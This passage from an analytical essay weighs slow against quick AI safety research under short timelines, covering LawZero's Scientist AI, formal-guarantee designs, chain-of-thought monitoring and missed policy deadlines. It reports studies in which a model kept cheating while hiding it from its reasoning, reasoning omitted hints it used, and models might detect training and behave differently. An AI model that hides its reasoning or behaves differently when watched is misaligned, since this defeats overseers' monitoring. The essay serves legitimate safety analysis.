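| 10 years | 8% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

If the lag is longer than about six years, most of the value comes from findings that carry over to the dominant design. If the chance of adoption is 1 per cent instead of 5, those findings make up three quarters of the value at a lag of only three years. A researcher with a slow project can therefore protect much of its value by testing her ideas on ordinary language models along the way.

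The table uses the same chance of adoption for every lag, but that chance probably shrinks as the dominant design improves. If it halves every three years, the replacement is worth 2.4 instead of 4.7 at a lag of three years.

On the other hand, companies would be most willing to switch if the dominant design turned out to be dangerous, which is also when switching would improve safety the most. Suppose that in half of all cases the gain is 400 and the chance of adoption is 9 per cent, and in the other half the gain is zero and the chance is 1 per cent. The averages are still 200 and 5 per cent, but multiplying them would undervalue this kind of insurance, giving 10 before any delay when the replacement is worth 18.

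### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that forms theories about the world and uses them to answer questions but has no goals of its own. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a Predictor that is trained differently from a language model. Its training data counts only direct measurements, the results of running code and proved mathematics as facts. Everything else is recorded as something someone said, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. It therefore learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

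The training also never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. LawZero compares the danger to a footballer who plays for Brazil and forecasts its results, and who could make his forecast accurate by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. The rule excludes the reinforcement learning that companies use to train models to complete tasks, because that training rewards a model for its effects on the world.

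Separate code checks each answer before releasing it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that the steps would work, then a 30 per cent chance that giving this answer would lead to harm. The system therefore gives no answer.

The formal case for safety is in a paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They prove that

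$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\le C\times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by similar training error. $C$ is the most that training can multiply such a share. The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small, and neither can be computed directly in practice.

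Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Their example is a Predictor that checks a mental health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$.

They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors could easily have a common cause. If a single false belief about what harms vulnerable people produced all of them, the share could be close to one in a hundred.

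Bengio and colleagues propose testing the argument by training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none would not prove it. They also specify what converting raw text into facts and records must achieve, but give no finished method for doing it.

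LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, stated that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The theorem doesn't establish that a Predictor would perform as well as a language model of the same size. That depends on further, untested assumptions. The safety case also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any agent built on top of the Predictor. Companies sell agents, so this last gap matters most if Scientist AI is to replace their models.

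LawZero doesn't plan to replace existing models soon. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that its immediate goal is to attach a guardrail to them, which would block actions it rates as too risky. A vice-president told him a completely new model would come "maybe at the end". LawZero then had about 40 staff and hoped to have 100 within a year.

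In September LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) says the money will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, a favourable magazine article from November, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

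The guardrail plan avoids most of the lock-in problem. Suppose a guardrail brings a safety gain of 20, a tenth of the replacement's 200, but has a 40 per cent chance of adoption and a hazard of 0.10. With a three-year lag, the guardrail is worth 5.9 and the replacement 4.7. The replacement is worth more only if the lag is less than about a year and a half.

To get the guardrail adopted, LawZero has to convince the people who run monitoring at AI companies. They will want to see it catch harmful actions that their current monitors miss, without blocking much harmless work. It also has to be affordable, since companies such as OpenAI already pay for monitoring. The best time to show this is before companies hand most of their research to AI, but a guardrail that arrives too late for one model could still be used on the next.

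Before adopting a replacement, heads of research would want a Predictor that matches a language model trained with the same computing power, and evidence that agents built on it are safe. They would need both before AI systems take over the design of their successors. LawZero would almost certainly not have both by 2027, the AI Futures Project's date for AI that could do this. It could have them by 2031, Ryan Greenblatt's median, only if its early products led quickly to a much larger system.

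Some of LawZero's work is useful whichever design dominates. LawZero lists a study in which Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models while the models read a passage. The models could often identify exactly which sentence was affected. They could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used during training. A model might therefore be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently, which anyone who tests language models would want to know.

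### Designs with formal guarantees

Some researchers want a mathematical guarantee about what an AI system will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, describes three parts that such a system needs. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier uses the world model to check that the AI will meet the specification. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme of this kind.

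For an AI that balances a power grid, the world model would describe how electricity flows through the network, and the specification would set limits on voltage and frequency. The AI would submit each plan with a proof that the plan stays within those limits, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. The check works even if nobody understands how the AI found the plan, so a language model could produce the plan. Like LawZero's guardrail, the method could be added to the dominant design.

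AI has become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, which removes one of the main obstacles to this approach. The harder problem is the world model, because a proof that the grid will stay stable is only as reliable as the description of the grid it uses. Nobody has a comparable description of how millions of people will respond to a chatbot, so the approach looks most promising for machines and infrastructure and least promising for general assistants.

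Its supporters would first have to show grid operators and their regulators a verified controller that performs about as well as an unverified one and has a world model that stays accurate under unusual conditions. Each operator's deadline is when it chooses its next control system. To influence how companies build general-purpose AI, the researchers would have to show much more, probably within the same few years that LawZero has.

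### Reasoning that people can read

Developers may also lose a useful feature of the dominant design. Reasoning models write out their steps in a chain of thought. On hard tasks, a model may need to write these steps down, so a monitor that reads them can sometimes catch a harmful plan before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls this a new but fragile opportunity for safety.

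The position paper warned that developers could lose this without meaning to. If they reward only correct results, a model's reasoning may drift into shorthand that nobody can follow. If they penalise suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide it. A few months earlier, OpenAI researchers had penalised a model for writing about cheating, and it kept cheating but mentioned it less. Developers could also adopt designs that reason in strings of numbers instead of words, which Meta researchers had tried on a small scale in 2024.

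Readable reasoning is not always complete. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, researchers planted hints to the answers in questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. But the model could easily use these hints without writing anything down, and monitoring should work better on tasks too hard for a model to do without written reasoning.

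Later evidence was more encouraging. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not made them much harder to monitor. They also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though this takes more computing power. Those models are now a year old, and these findings may not hold for models trained with much more reinforcement learning.

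Whether to pay that cost depends on quasi-option value. Suppose keeping the reasoning readable costs a company 2 units this year, and there is a one in five chance that research will show that readable reasoning can prevent harm worth 20 units. If the company keeps the reasoning readable and decides after the research, its expected gain is $0.2\times20-2=2$. If it gives up readability and can restore it later at a cost of $c$, its expected gain is $0.2\times(20-c)$. Keeping the reasoning readable is better if restoring it would cost more than 10 units, which is plausible if the company would have to retrain its models.

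Researchers who want to preserve readable reasoning have to persuade heads of research before each large training run, and especially before a company commits to a design that reasons without words. They need to show that monitors reading the model's reasoning catch dangerous behaviour that tests of its actions alone would miss. Scientist AI is designed to offer something similar, since it must state in ordinary language the intermediate claims behind its more considered answers. But Bengio and colleagues concede that it could hold beliefs that never appear in those statements.

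### Reasons to expect weak lock-in

The historical evidence for lock-in is weaker than its fame suggests. Klein's *Paul David on Path Dependence* (2007) points out that critics have seriously contested the facts of David's examples, including the keyboard and VHS's victory over Betamax. Even a real case of lock-in can end if people coordinate. In 1886, after months of preparation, railways in the American South changed the gauge of about 11,500 miles of track in roughly two days.

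AI developers have also changed their methods quickly. Transformers, invented in 2017, replaced earlier networks for language within a few years. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in late 2024, and rivals followed within months. These changes show that the choice of design stays open ($S_d$ in the formula). But because both made models more capable, they are much weaker evidence about $a$, the chance that companies would adopt a design whose main advantage is safety.

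Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before they are widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to produce the chips.

AI may make switching cheaper by rewriting software and running experiments for a team with an unusual design. But the dominant design's developers have the same help and usually far more computing power, so the gap between the designs might not shrink. AI would also do little to reduce the cost of the final training run.

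Regulation could have a larger effect. If a law raised the chance of adoption in the earlier example from 5 to 50 per cent, the replacement would be worth ten times as much. A legislature is unlikely to require a design that nobody has shown to work, so the research would have to produce a convincing prototype first. A legislature could more easily require a property, such as reasoning that a monitor can follow. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's proposed limits on AI capability could in effect require that property if companies adopted them, because the first limit depends on monitoring.

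There would be good evidence that lock-in is weak if a small team matched a leading language model using a different training method and similar computing power, or if a large company moved its main model to a new design and kept most of its customers. The most relevant evidence for safety research would be a company accepting a slower or more expensive model because it was easier to monitor, and continuing to do so after a rival had stopped.

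## Do short timelines justify dropping slow research?

Research on a new AI design may still be worth doing even if it will finish too late to replace the dominant design. The results can help with smaller or later decisions, so dropping the project makes sense only if the same people and money would do more good elsewhere.

In a comment on Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël argued that short timelines would usually justify dropping slow research. He estimated that they make long-term research less useful by "probably a factor of 10". If only months or a few years remain, theory with no immediate use takes time away from monitoring current models or working on policy.

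He gave no calculation, but the constant hazard from the earlier examples allows a rough check. At 0.25 per year, a study that takes about nine years loses nine tenths of its value, while a three-year study loses about half. A factor of ten may be fair for theory that needs a decade, but it is too harsh for a three-year project.

Slow research can still be worth more than quick research after a large discount for arriving late. If a line of theory would, without a deadline, be worth thirty times as much as the quick alternative, it is still worth three times as much after losing nine tenths of its value. Charbel-Raphaël doubts that theory starts with such an advantage. The better choice also depends on the researcher, because someone who has spent years on decision theory may not be much good at monitoring models.

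### Handing unfinished work to AI

Nesov accepts that people may have no hope of finishing some research for decades, but he argues that it can still be worth starting because future AI systems could continue it. His main example is agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose. People who have worked out part of a theory can tell an AI what to develop next. Without that work, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which research to pursue.

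The benefit comes mostly from this guidance, since the labour saved may be tiny. Suppose a theory needs twenty years of human work, and AI that works ten times as fast arrives in two years. If people do the first two years of the work, the AI finishes the rest in 1.8 years instead of taking 2 years to do it all. Their work brings the result forward by only about ten weeks, so it matters mainly if, without it, the AI would have worked on something else or nobody could have judged the AI's results.

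Nikola Jurkovic replied that somebody still has to choose to pursue the research. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect an approach, they are unlikely to assign their AI workforce to it, and the early work will probably be wasted. Researchers should therefore work harder to be credible and to explain how their research would reduce risk. They should also prepare to supervise AI researchers, since companies may want human experts to do this.

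John Wentworth thought company leaders would matter much less. He argued that outsiders can use the best models for their own research as long as one leading company sells access to them, so the important thing is to learn how to use them well. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies would keep most of their computing power for themselves once AI could automate research. Thane Ruthenis added that they might stop selling their best models. If progress accelerated, models ninety days behind the best could be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

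OpenAI's limits on who can use its strongest cybersecurity and biology capabilities partly support Ruthenis's argument. But a theorist outside the AI companies can still buy access to very capable models, so she does not yet need an executive's approval to continue her work with AI.

Several commenters raised a more basic objection, that the AI doing the research may be untrustworthy. In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, people could at least score each proposed fix on existing safety tests. Agent foundations has few such tests, and a subtly wrong theory could look convincing. One commenter concluded that the most useful things to produce now are ways to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work at all. Charbel-Raphaël warned that poor early theory could also steer AI towards bad ideas.

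He also suspects that people who have worked on theory for years are attracted to the argument for handing it over because it justifies what they already do. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but people who do quick work have a similar interest in believing that time is short.

### Planning for more than one future

David Manheim agreed with Nesov for a different reason. He thinks people treat their most likely scenario as certain, and so undervalue research that would be very useful in another one. Early general-purpose AI could arrive soon while superintelligence remains far off, and making the early systems safe might not make superintelligence safe. Theory that came too late for those systems could still help with superintelligence. By Ryan Greenblatt's figures, decisions made after 2036 account for 40 per cent of the total importance.

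Slow projects are also useful before they finish. Interim results can inform early choices, and the people a project trains can move to an urgent problem. Early work can improve the research question too. A team that sets out to prove that an AI will never deceive its users may discover within months that nobody has a usable definition of deception. Anyone designing a quick test for deception would want to know that.

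Quick projects also have some of these benefits. Forethought points out that work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. Training people is therefore a reason to prefer slow research only if slow research teaches them something that quick work does not.

Some research is slow because the process it studies is slow. A commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of ageing, where researchers have to follow people for decades. AI may one day analyse such records in an afternoon, but it can't go back and take measurements that nobody took. Similarly, if nobody collects the first year of data on how children who grow up with chatbots learn to write, no later advance in AI can fully replace it.

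### Waiting for cheaper engineering

Jurkovic also recommended delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes little effort relative to other work. AI has already reduced that effort. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the programming at major AI companies.

Suppose a project would take four years of coding at today's speed, and that speed doubles every year. If the team starts now and adopts better tools as they appear, it finishes in about 1.9 years. If it waits two years, it needs only about nine months of work but finishes about ten months later than if it had started now. Waiting saves more than half the labour, and the team can spend the two years on something else.

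A software team that starts early can change its tools halfway through, so it falls behind only if its early choices lock it into old ones. This makes the comparison people sometimes draw with interstellar travel misleading. A spacecraft launched later with a better engine can overtake an earlier one because the earlier one can't change its engine on the way.

The case for waiting therefore depends on falling engineering costs, not on a close deadline. It would hold even if the decision the project informs were thirty years away, and a close deadline weakens it because the delay could make the results late. The deadline argument favours quick experiments over slow theory, whereas falling engineering costs may be a reason to do the theory now and leave a large experiment for later.

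Some engineering shouldn't wait, such as finding a security flaw before an attacker does or building a tool that other researchers need. Jurkovic notes that working software may be especially good at persuading a company to take an approach seriously, so a researcher who postpones all her engineering could lose the credibility she needs to have AI continue her work.

### Deadlines as excuses

A deadline can make a fast study more valuable than a better, slower one, but it doesn't make weak evidence stronger. The safety test that was right 55% of the time was worth nothing even before the release, because its result could not change the company's choice. Anyone who uses a deadline to defend a poor study still has to show that the study could change a decision.

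Treating the early end of an AI forecast as the deadline for every decision would repeat a mistake from climate politics. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that warming would probably reach 1.5 degrees between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. According to Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, headlines turned this range of 12 to 34 years into a 12-year deadline.

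Asayama and colleagues also warn that people under a tight deadline neglect considerations that seem less urgent, such as whether a policy is fair, and look for ways to extend the deadline, such as reflecting sunlight to hold temperatures down while emissions continue. If the disaster doesn't come when predicted, the public may stop believing the science.

Uncertainty also tends to get lost as a forecast spreads. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) studied forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than others did.

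Claiming an emergency can also shut out critics. Bennett School (2021) quotes the geographer Mike Hulme's warning that declaring a climate emergency invites "the suspension of normal governance" and "shallow thinking and deliberation". In AI policy, a deadline two years away is little reason to skip a month of outside review, because if a critic finds that a study measured the wrong thing, people still have time to act on the correction.

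### Did earlier windows close?

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, promised new AI rules within "months", not "years". The Hill reported that Congress had acted on none of the proposals by the end of that year. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* reported that Congress still could not agree. A researcher who abandoned a three-year study in June 2023 because it would miss these rules would have been wrong, since the study would have finished before Congress passed any.

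In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that the window for "proactive risk prevention" was closing fast. That period ended in April 2026. According to Amodei, California, New York and Illinois passed disclosure laws, while Anthropic was still asking for a federal standard.

The warning about danger was fairly accurate. A year before that post, Anthropic predicted that models might pose real cybersecurity and weapons risks within two to three years. Amodei later wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had shown the cybersecurity risk to be real, and that biological risks might soon follow.

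But he still thought there was time to legislate. He now wants outside testing to be compulsory and the government to be able to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. He also thinks detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks. Lawmakers had partly lost the chance to act before the danger appeared, but they could still pass a law, with better evidence about what it should cover.

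Congress had a deadline in the 2026 midterm elections. In mid-September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the vote had almost gone. Senator John Kennedy told the reporters that a bill was certainly impossible before the midterms and probably impossible in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Two weeks later, bipartisan talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). But by 4 December the subject was back, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). A study that missed the election could still help shape a bill in the next Congress.

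Vaguer warnings are harder to check. In September 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that "the window is closing to shape AI" (UN News, 2025). Kamala Harris used almost the same words in October 2026 (The News International, *‘Window is shutting’*, 2026). Neither phrase specifies which choice will close or when. When Guterres spoke, the UN had already set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI governance (Digital Watch, *UN Secretary-General warns humanity cannot rely on algorithms*), so researchers could expect further chances to be heard there.

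In August 2008 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, announced that the world had 100 months to avoid a climate disaster. When the time ran out in December 2016, Hulme (2016) asked in *Deadline-ism* what exactly it was now too late for. Someone who claims that an AI window is closing should likewise be able to name the decision, the people who will make it and what would show that it was still open.

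### How much should a missed deadline count?

A string of "last chance" warnings should lower confidence in the next one, but how much depends on the probabilities the earlier warnings gave. Suppose a funder finds two advisers equally credible. One puts the chance that a window will close within a year at 90 per cent, and the other at 10 per cent. If the window is still open a year later, the funder's confidence in the first adviser should fall from 50 to 10 per cent. If both advisers repeat their forecasts each year and the window stays open for two more years, it should fall to about 0.1 per cent.

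Modest warnings lose credibility much more slowly. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares a theory in which a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening on each of three occasions with one in which it has no chance. If the two theories start out equally likely and no disaster happens, the first is still 48.5 per cent likely to be right. The paper's main example is a doctor who warns a patient against taking ever larger doses of an untested drug. The patient survives several doses, decides the doctor is a fraud, and dies from the next dose.

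This defence fits claims about dangerous AI better than claims about a last chance to legislate. More capable models can do more damage, so the fact that earlier ones were harmless is weak evidence that the next will be. But a legislature does not necessarily become less able to act each year, and a failed bill can help a later one succeed, as SB 1047 did for SB 53.

The newest warnings are too recent to judge. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, sees "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. If no takeover happens in that time, that should count only slightly against his estimate, because he did not call a takeover likely.

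People can guard against endless extensions by choosing in advance when they will reconsider, and that date should be based on the forecast they want to test. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed in 2025 that people worried about AI should seriously rethink their focus on doom if the world in 2028 still felt much the same. A commenter replied that this was too early a test, because most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period.

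### One slow project under three assumptions

Suppose a team can spend six years on a slow project or on a series of quick studies. Each year of quick studies is worth 2 if the results arrive in time. The slow project produces an interim finding worth 1 after a year and a final result worth 19 after six. The team could also spend one year on the slow project, publish the interim finding, and switch to quick studies.

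The choice that this research informs could be one of three kinds:

- **Hard deadline:** the choice closes for good after three years.
- **Revisable choice:** a company chooses after three years but can change its mind. Later results keep three fifths of their value, as the late report did in the two-period release example.
- **Long timelines:** the choice is fifteen years away.

With a hard deadline or a revisable choice, there is also a one in ten chance that someone uses AI to finish the slow project just before the three years are up, if the team has done at least the first year of work. With long timelines, AI can't do this within the six years.

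| | Quick studies only | Slow project only | One slow year, then quick studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard deadline | 6.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Revisable choice | 9.6 | 13.2 | 10.5 |
| Long timelines | 12.0 | 20.0 | 11.0 |

Under the hard deadline, finishing the slow project is the worst plan, as Charbel-Raphaël would expect. But starting it is still worthwhile, because the first year of work gives AI something to continue. This holds if AI has more than about a 5 per cent chance of finishing the project in time and would not have taken up the idea without the team's work.

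If the choice can be revised, the team should stay with the slow project as long as late results keep more than about 36 per cent of their value.

With long timelines, the slow project is worth the most but isn't urgent. The team could do six years of quick studies first and still finish the slow project three years before the choice. Waiting might also make the engineering cheaper. Only work that can't be postponed, such as collecting data year by year, needs to start now.

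The team will rarely know which assumption is right. If the revisable choice and long timelines are equally likely, staying with the slow project is best when the chance of a hard deadline is below about 59 per cent. If the project could wait without loss under long timelines, then long timelines no longer favour starting now, and that threshold falls to about 25 per cent.
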